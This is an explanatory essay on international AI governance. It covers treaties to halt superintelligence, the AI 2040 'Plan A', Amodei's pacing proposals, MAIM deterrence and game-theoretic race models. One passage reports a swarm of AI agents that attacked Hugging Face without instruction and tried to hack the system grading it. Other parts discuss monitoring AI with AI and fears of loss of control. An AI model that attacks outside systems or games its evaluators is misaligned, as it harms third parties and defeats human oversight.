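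The treaty suits the models of 2025 better than today's. Scher and colleagues assumed that companies could safely keep running existing models, because those models could not yet do much to advance AI research. They warned that once models could do a large part of that research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used them for, which is much harder than looking for forbidden training runs. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be speeding up its own development, since programmers now rely heavily on AI to build AI.

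### Plan A: slow down, then start again

Plan A would slow progress and use the extra time, whereas the treaty would stop progress for as long as necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the reasoning behind Plan A as the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

*AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, sets out the plan as a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

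*Executive summary* describes a scenario in which the United States proposes a deal in 2029, after a series of alarming AI advances, and China accepts. China shares the American fears and is losing the race, so a tie would suit it. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and expect to bring roughly 98.5 percent of existing chips into audited data centers. New training stops everywhere while they negotiate the rest of the deal.

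Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on how capable models may be. Both countries raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still build the models, and people everywhere can use them. Each government regulates its own companies, so there is no global regulator.

Companies would also have to publish their AI research, a rule called total research transparency. They would have less reason to race for discoveries because they could not keep the results to themselves. But anyone running a secret project could read the research too. Scher and colleagues would instead ban much of this research.

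In 2035 the two countries pause again, with AI at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these models in guarded data centers, where other AI systems watch them and refer anything suspicious to people. The models spend the next five years working out how to make more powerful AI safe. Scher and colleagues had already considered this use of AI and thought it might work if developers were far more careful than they are today. But they called relying on it "an irresponsible gamble", because the first such models might be impossible to control or unable to solve the problem in time.

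The AI Futures Project thinks waiting longer would also be dangerous. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons for decades, but their last treaty expired in 2026, and an AI agreement could break down too. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might build a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade. Eventually, better chips and algorithms could let people build such a system with easily hidden equipment.

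By about 2040, if researchers are very confident that the models can be trusted, the two governments give the models the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Work on superintelligence begins only after this handover. Alexander would wait until 2100 if the models reported that they needed that long. This is the strangest part of the plan, and it would be reckless unless the five years of research had succeeded.

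Plan A is vague about who decides how fast to go. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in detail how the two governments would watch and threaten each other, but hardly explains how they would make decisions. *Total research transparency would be nice* presents open research as the answer, since everyone could judge the risks from the same evidence. But governments that see the same evidence may still disagree about how much risk to accept, and Plan A needs them to agree every time they raise the limit.

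### The main objections

A treaty meant to prevent catastrophe might start a war, because if American forces bombed a data center in China, Beijing might retaliate even if it had signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would consider such attacks anyway, and that clear rules make them less likely by warning everyone in advance. An attack would have to be a last resort, aimed only at the forbidden project, and the Council would review it afterward. But because the Council needs consensus, the attacker could probably block any finding against itself.

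Plan A is meant to make enforcement less dangerous. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's computing power without attacking its homeland. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. These measures might well be safer than bombing Chinese or American soil. But the two governments would have to give each other power over some of their most valuable machines, and Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host data centers that could be attacked.

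These threats also matter if the deal collapses. Both countries would build many more chips during the slowdown, so a new race could go much faster than the one they had avoided. Forethought argues that this matters little if a race without a deal would almost certainly have ended in disaster. But if the risk was only about 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, a broken deal could leave the world much worse off. Plan A answers that either side would destroy the other's new chips if it saw a breach. To enforce the deal this way, a government would have to be willing to lose its own chips in retaliation.

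Critics also fear that restraint would give governments too much power. Officials would track AI researchers, interview them and punish forbidden work, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest protecting the public by keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control between countries and being open about how officials use them. That answer is reasonable to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but to anyone else the treaty creates new surveillance powers to prevent something that might never happen. Other countries also object that the United States and China would make the main decisions in both proposals.

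Delaying advanced AI would also lead to more deaths if it could cure diseases. Scher and colleagues accept this loss and try to limit it by allowing medical and other specialized AI. The AI Futures Project denies that people would have to give up much. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, and Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035. Those forecasts assume that brilliant AI arrives on schedule and stays under control. If it were less useful or took longer to build, a slowdown would bring far fewer benefits to make up for the wait.

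### What agreed restraint depends on

The case for agreed restraint holds only if loss of control is a serious danger and extra time reduces it. If companies can already keep each new generation of models under control, a pause gives up benefits for little added safety. If five years of research by brilliant AI would not solve the problem, Plan A only postpones the danger, and the world would need something closer to the treaty.

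Leaders in both countries have to believe in the danger as well. A president who thinks it is a hoax will see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma and race, and a rival who expects this will race too. Scher and colleagues say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but expect that to change once leaders understand the risk.

Both proposals also depend on dangerous AI continuing to require large numbers of specialized chips. If a few hundred ordinary computers were enough, neither could work for long. While the chips are still necessary, each government has to be able to find a secret project and stop it before it succeeds.

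The two countries must also get the rest of the world to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. The threats used to enforce the agreement must also be less likely to cause a war than a race would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think agreed inspections and penalties such as sanctions are unlikely to lead to war. But they could not tell whether threats to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI projects would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war.

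## Positions between racing and a treaty

Amodei fears losing control of AI but doubts that China would keep a treaty, and he wants American companies to slow down while the United States stays ahead. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors would have each government threaten to sabotage a rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. Sheehan would have each country make its own AI safer and let the other see how. All three proposals could start without a binding agreement.

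### Slowing down while ahead

Amodei came to his position from the camp that wants democracies to lead in AI. In January 2026 he opposed selling advanced chips to China, which was several years behind in producing them. He expected companies to build extremely powerful AI within those years, and saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI, which in four years had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In July Anthropic was still pressing for tighter export controls and a longer lead, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

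Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of the AI companies wanted a way to slow down. In an open letter published on July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the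 swarm tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when others called for a pause. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Now they can study these behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on this work.

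Amodei's view of China did not change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had argued for years that a lead would allow time for safety, and Amodei was now proposing to use some of that time.

The September essay sets out three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so others could check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed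 to the first step.

By November Amodei had an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Washington has already done something like this. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

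The most novel part requires a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The rule is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without any person understanding what is happening.

The rule would slow companies more as AI speeds up development. If a company needs a year to produce each generation of models, a 90-day wait would add at most a quarter to that time. If AI cut the time to three months, the same wait could double it. The real effect would be smaller because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

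Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself and has delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that if companies kept to such a wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei supports three bills, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The requirement was meant to catch smugglers, but inspectors could use the same technology to count chips under an agreement.

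### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has attacked the plan since September. If the companies think AI is moving too fast, he asked, why do they need the government's permission to slow down? *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as proof that they are bluffing. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks also called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the alarm, was "orchestrated". After the November essay, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, according to an Axios report cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

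Amodei's company, Anthropic, answered the question about permission by saying that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This explains why Anthropic wants a common rule, though a seriously worried company could still do more on its own than wait 14 days.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Large companies can afford audits and licensed tests more easily than small ones, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The waiting period would most set back whoever has the strongest model, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that to be Anthropic in September. But if everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's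 competitors apparently did not see the plan as a trap. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably in September. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on a single day around the start of December.

Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei's motives, but he wants more regulation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly addresses this objection, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. Until Congress passes something like it, the evaluators depend on the companies' consent.

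### Would China join?

Amodei hopes to keep China behind and also win its cooperation. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during talks, so it is unclear what China would gain by slowing down.

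Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting an AI cold war while denying it. Shultz notes that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard sees a contradiction in the plan's assumption that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

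Amodei can reply that his first two steps don't need China's consent. The United States could slow down somewhat, keep its lead and be safer. Whether it would be safe enough depends on how long the problem takes to solve. Amodei speaks of a year or two, while Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any American lead could last. Lifland also doubts that officials can tell which models are safe enough to release, because the science of risk assessment is poor, and would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies' judgment.

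Mowshowitz likes much of the legislation but objects to the strategy behind it. Anthropic tries to stay ahead so that competitors will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", but competitors then copy its speed as well. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that a company can set an example without being first, though less effectively.

### Deterrence by sabotage

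In March 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would act if a rival tried to build superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control, so other governments would have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

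Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Neither government makes a bid for dominance because each knows that doing so would provoke sabotage. The three think the United States and China are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are easy to damage. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since China would notice the huge data centers and might attack them.

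The threat works only if governments can detect what their rivals are doing with AI. Satellites can spot a large data center during the years it takes to build, but they cannot show what it is used for. The most important warning sign in the paper is AI research that runs without people, with each system improving the next. A government would need spies, hacked communications or inspections to detect that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI could help carry out inspections without exposing trade secrets.

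A government that saw a threatening project could respond with increasing force:

1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has come.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data or hackers quietly degrade the model.
3. It launches open cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or on nearby power plants.
4. It bombs the data center.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

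Escalation could begin with a mistake at any of these stages. Suppose Chinese hackers quietly damage an American training run and American engineers find out. Washington might see the sabotage as a limited warning or as the start of a larger attack. It could move the project to a hidden site, which would alarm Beijing further, or retaliate against the Chinese power grid, which also supplies hospitals. The paper recommends that governments reduce this danger by telling each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and by building large data centers far from cities.

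The comparison with nuclear weapons has drawn much of the criticism. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND argued against it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, to prevent something that had not happened yet, which is closer to preventive war.

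In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold examines whether governments can detect each other's progress in AI. Counting chips and data centers may not reveal a breakthrough in algorithms, and the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 suggests that outsiders can misjudge how far a laboratory has come. A government could miss a breakthrough and have no chance to stop it, or imagine one and start a needless war. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that governments need clear red lines, drawn early enough to leave time to act.

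Sabotage may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Bombing a data center can interrupt a training run, but it does not destroy a finished model if a copy exists elsewhere. A state that expected attacks would keep copies and spread out its equipment.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the main idea against its critics. They argued that governments do not need perfect information, because a state planning a bid for dominance cannot be sure of hiding it from foreign intelligence services. They added that talks could make the red lines clearer over time. This is a fair reply to the demand for certainty, since ordinary deterrence also works under uncertainty. It does less to address the fear of false alarms, because a nervous government with poor information may attack a harmless project.

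Events since then have made the red line harder to draw. Amodei points out that companies have used AI to improve parts of their work for years, though people often talk about recursive self-improvement as if it either happens or doesn't. AI's share of that work has grown without any obvious moment when a rival should intervene. A waiting period like Amodei's might help if each country adopted it and could check that the other was following it, because each government would have more time to notice a powerful new model before that model helped build the next one.

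### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan uses the name "AI safety in parallel" for a plan in which each government adopts safeguards for its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries would therefore make most of the important decisions domestically.

Talks would then let each side learn from the other's methods and find out what the other was doing. Without such information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned caution to win, and may drop their own precautions in response. The talks could take place in the official dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to set up after their Beijing summit in May, and researchers and others outside government could discuss less sensitive subjects.

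A treaty that limits training runs requires confidence that the other side is obeying it, because a country that obeys alone may fall behind. A country can test its own models without that danger. The talks also don't depend on believing Chinese officials. If they say they take a risk "very seriously", Americans can ask how they test for it, and the detail in their answers would show whether they had thought about it. Sheehan describes this as confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions.

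American officials could also learn from China's system for registering and testing models, though Sheehan does not want the United States to copy it. China's early rules mainly protected censorship, but officials have since used the same system to label AI-generated content and regulate companion chatbots, and are starting to develop safeguards for AI agents. Sheehan thinks these rules have not dramatically slowed Chinese innovation. If he is right, that is some evidence against the claim that any regulation at home would let the other side win.

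The main objection is that this approach does not slow the race. Two governments could test their models carefully, tell each other about their methods and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. They would also have no way to find a secret project, since officials can describe only what they choose to. And because an American precaution could protect the whole world while setting back only the United States by, say, six months, governments acting in their own interest may each take less care than both would prefer.

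Sheehan admits that the approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. Defenders of the approach reply that cooperation has to start somewhere, and that officials who already understand each other's safety work would be better placed to negotiate something stronger. That is plausible if the two countries have years to build up to a stronger agreement. If AI is already accelerating as Amodei describes, they may still be comparing test methods when they need to agree on limits.

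### Where these positions stand on the ladder

Sheehan's proposal covers the exchange of testing methods and domestic rules, the second and third steps on the ladder of cooperation. Amodei would begin with rules at home and among democracies. He praises the new incident hotline with China, the lowest step, and would accept verified limits with Beijing if they proved possible, but he rejects a moratorium. Deterrence does not fit neatly on the ladder because it needs a hotline and some of the openness that comes with declared training runs, but relies on threats instead of consent to achieve the effect of a ban on superintelligence.

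| Position | Premises from the case for competing | Premises from the case for restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing down while ahead | An authoritarian lead would be dangerous, and chip controls can prevent one | People could lose control of AI, and extra time reduces that risk |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage, and promises alone will not stop a rival | A race could lead to war or loss of control, and governments can detect a dangerous project |
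| Safety work in parallel | Binding agreements are out of reach for now, and the rivalry will continue | AI disasters could cross borders, and China has its own reasons to prevent them |

Parallel safety work is compatible with either of the other two positions, but slowing down while ahead may clash with deterrence. Anthropic hopes for a long and growing American lead. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how great powers behave, such a lead would give China a strong reason to sabotage American data centers. Amodei's slower pace might reassure Beijing that the United States was not making a bid for dominance, but only if Beijing could see that the slowdown was real and did not regard the chip controls as part of such a bid.

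## What each state gains by breaking an agreement

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called the hope for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He reasoned that any government able to see the danger of superintelligence would also see the prize, and would race ahead for fear that its rival was about to. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this, arguing that a government gains nothing by cheating if the catastrophe it risks is bad enough compared with the prize.

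Either of them could be right, depending on how much a government values winning, losing and avoiding catastrophe, and how likely it thinks each outcome is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum only ranked the outcomes, which is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Calculating how bad a catastrophe must be to turn one game into the other requires numerical estimates of those values and probabilities.

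### A simplified example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks. Two equally capable countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause until someone can build it safely. For each country, the outcome is worth 1 if it wins by building a superintelligence first and keeping it under control, 0 if its rival does, and −C if there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if one country races and 25 percent if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins, and two racers are equally likely to win. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of eventually winning safely.

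| One country's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

If both states race, for example, they avoid catastrophe 75 percent of the time and each wins half of those cases, for an expected gain of 0.375. The other 25 percent of the time, each loses C.

If the rival pauses, racing pays better than pausing as long as C is below 2.33. If the rival races, racing pays better as long as C is below 3.75. That leaves three possibilities:

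- **C below 2.33:** This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing pays whatever the rival does.
- **C between 2.33 and 3.75:** This is a stag hunt, so each country does best by matching its rival.
- **C above 3.75:** Each country does best by pausing, whatever its rival does.

A country gains by breaking an agreement only in the prisoner's dilemma. Cheating raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 if C is 1, but lowers it to 0.4 if C is 3.

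In a stag hunt, a country may still race because it distrusts its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. The trust required depends heavily on C. If C is 2.5, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 83 percent likely to pause. If C is 3, the threshold falls to 43 percent.

The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose a safe loss is worth 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the technology. Pausing together is then worth 0.75, and the thresholds fall from 2.33 and 3.75 to about 0.67 and 1.38. Governments that could accept a rival's victory need much less fear of catastrophe to keep an agreement.

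Leaders will differ even more if they disagree about the probability of catastrophe. If a leader thinks that racing alone carries a 2 percent risk instead of 15 percent, and a safe loss is again worth 0, cheating is the better choice until C reaches 24. The blog post calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the race to become a stag hunt. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, both compared with nobody building superintelligence, a 10 percent risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. The post responds to Hunter Ash, a writer who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That holds only if doom is no worse than victory is good. One reader objected that a leader might consider victory as good as doom is bad, since superintelligence could decide whether people now alive die of old age.

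Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also compare AI competition to a stag hunt, but they are mostly thinking of trade and avoiding dangerous misunderstandings. One country's use of an AI model doesn't leave less of it for another, so both can gain from trade. This is a good reason to trade and keep talking, but it has little bearing on a race whose winner might dominate the loser.

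### Does a second racer make things worse?

In the example, a country that is sure its rival will race may still prefer to pause, because joining the race would raise the risk from 15 to 25 percent. If joining raised it only to 20 percent, pausing would be better only if C exceeded 8. If joining added no risk, pausing would never be better, because the country would face the same danger either way and might win by racing.

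Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that a second racer adds nothing. In their model, written at RAND, two countries choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a fast one. If either country goes fast, both pay a cost c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

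(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and a careful country beats a fast one 20 percent of the time. A country then gains 3 on average by going fast against a careful rival, so each will do it unless the shared harm from going fast is greater than 3. If the harm is greater, the game is a stag hunt, and an agreement to be careful can hold. But however large the harm, a country that expects its rival to go fast will go fast too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this last result could change if two racers created more danger than one.

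In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers two countries that are ready to deploy AGI, where each compares going first with letting its rival go first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so the harm is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The catastrophe therefore gives neither country a reason to hold back, however severe it would be.

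Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, it is 80 percent likely to be safe, a catastrophe would cost 10, and the loser gets nothing. Counting the risk of catastrophe, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 3.75. But a country that expects its rival to deploy will deploy for any prize above 1.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If a catastrophe would cost 20, the region extends up to 6.25.

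A country that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has another reason to build first. If it thinks its system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's is 80 percent likely, building first seems to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. That reduction matters more the worse the catastrophe would be, so the people who fear AI most may be the most eager to build it first.

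Tan's comparison omits the possibility that neither country deploys yet, which is the outcome an agreement is meant to produce. The result applies to a race in which each side already expects the other to deploy, and it does not show that countries would break a working agreement. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the winner had to give the loser half the prize, neither country would have a reason to hurry.

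### How careful would racing countries be?

Countries can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely a disaster is. Each team also has some enmity toward the others, which lowers the value it places on a rival's success. At half enmity, a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, and at full enmity it is as bad as a disaster.

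Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the most able team's edge over the least able is as large as the edge a team gets by dropping all its precautions:

| What the teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
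| Everybody's ability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

The percentages show what drives the risk, though they are not forecasts. Less enmity makes the race safer, and in most cases so does having fewer teams. More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team cuts corners on safety to compensate if it knows it is weak, and two teams do the same to get ahead if they know they are closely matched.

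The weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny lead worth a large risk. The model also assumes that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. C in the earlier example is then zero, so the fear of extinction can never outweigh the fear of defeat.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck affects who wins. A number, m, sets how decisive a small lead is. If a country's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 88 percent when m is 10. Countries generally take fewer precautions as m rises, because each precaution they skip does more to raise their chance of winning.

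Luck also affects whether a race is safer when countries know each other's abilities. Two countries compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and harder if they learn that they are close. In the paper's main numerical example, this knowledge makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Inspections reveal how far each side has come, so they could make a race safer while the route to superintelligence is still unclear and more dangerous near the finish. But the countries in this model cannot use what they learn to negotiate or enforce a deal, which is the main purpose of inspections.

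Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force privately concluded it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race. These cases show how the model could apply, but they are weak evidence that it is right, because the paper offers only one case for each of the four situations it compares.

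The paper also suggests that if autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do, a democracy will take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. For judging a treaty, the paper's weakest assumption is that every country has to race and can choose only how carefully to do so.

### Why close rivals are the most likely to race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and let catastrophe be worse than defeat. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If a pausing country wins, there is none. The best choice also depends on how far apart the countries are, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. Four situations, which the paper calls worlds, can result:

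- **Preemption:** Both countries race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** Both pause.
- **Subversion:** The leading country pauses, but the one behind races to overtake it.

Preemption is most likely when the two countries are nearly equal, because cutting corners then makes the biggest difference to who wins. In the paper's main case, where the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low, a country that races against an equal rival that pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. By the paper's formulas, an agreement between equals can hold once C is above about 1.6, but a country will pause against a racing rival only if C is above about 8.9. The gap is wide because a second racer adds less than three percentage points to the risk. For most values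 of C in between, whether a country pauses depends on whether it trusts its rival to do the same.

Uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier. If that uncertainty doubles, cutting corners is less likely to decide the race, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A large lead removes the leading country's reason to race, but the country behind still has one. Suppose the leading country would win 95 percent of the time if both paused. It would then pause no matter how mild the catastrophe, because it would probably win anyway. The country behind could raise its chances from 5 to about 19 percent by racing, and would race unless C was above about 3.9. An agreement that locked in a large American lead would therefore leave China with most of the temptation to cheat.

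Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of the paper found that a wider gap between the two sides makes a race more dangerous if they are bitter enemies but less dangerous if they are milder rivals.

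The assumption that most favors a moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model is that a pause removes all risk and somebody still ends up with a safe superintelligence. A real pause might end before anyone learns how to build a safe one, and then the countries would have given up the prize or only postponed the danger. The 15 percent figure is also an assumption, based on surveys of AI researchers.

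### What happens if the cheater is caught

These results come from games that the countries play once. In practice, a cheater might be caught before it wins. Suppose the two countries in the simplified example start level, a safe loss is again worth 0, and the other country responds to a breach by racing too. If C is 1, a country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 35 percent. If C is 2, a 7 percent chance is enough. Even a country that considers catastrophe no worse than defeat would keep the agreement if it expected a 74 percent chance of being caught in time. An agreement can therefore survive a prisoner's dilemma if inspections are good enough, and chips that block unauthorized work would help by slowing the cheater down.

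But the threat of a race deters only a government that would rather pause together than race together. If a leader thinks there is no danger at all, both outcomes are worth 0.5, and the threat has no effect. Only some other penalty, such as sanctions, could deter that leader. Making the cheater stop would not be enough, because it would be no worse off than if it had complied.

Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game. In each round, the countries choose a pace and gain something from ordinary AI progress, and AGI may arrive. In one version, both promise to be careful, and if either breaks the promise, both go fast forever. The agreement can hold if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime.

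The agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. In a simpler version of the model, each country picks one pace and sticks to it. To make up for any temptation to go fast, the ordinary benefits of being careful must be nine times as large when AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving each round as when it has a 10 percent chance. Supporters of competition say that threats of retaliation fail because the winner of the race ends the game. In this model, the threats weaken as the last round becomes more likely, rather than failing outright.

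Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends a series of such games to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Root finds that these dangers could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Leaders, voters and companies

A government acts on the payoffs it perceives, and two governments may perceive them differently. Suppose that in the simplified example Washington thinks C is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 5. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will pause whatever Washington does. The less frightened country races alone, so each has a reason to hide its fear. Yet a stag hunt ends well only if each country believes the other is frightened enough to keep its word. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Roussel and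 colleagues treat C as an objective fact in their model, though they acknowledge that governments act on their beliefs.

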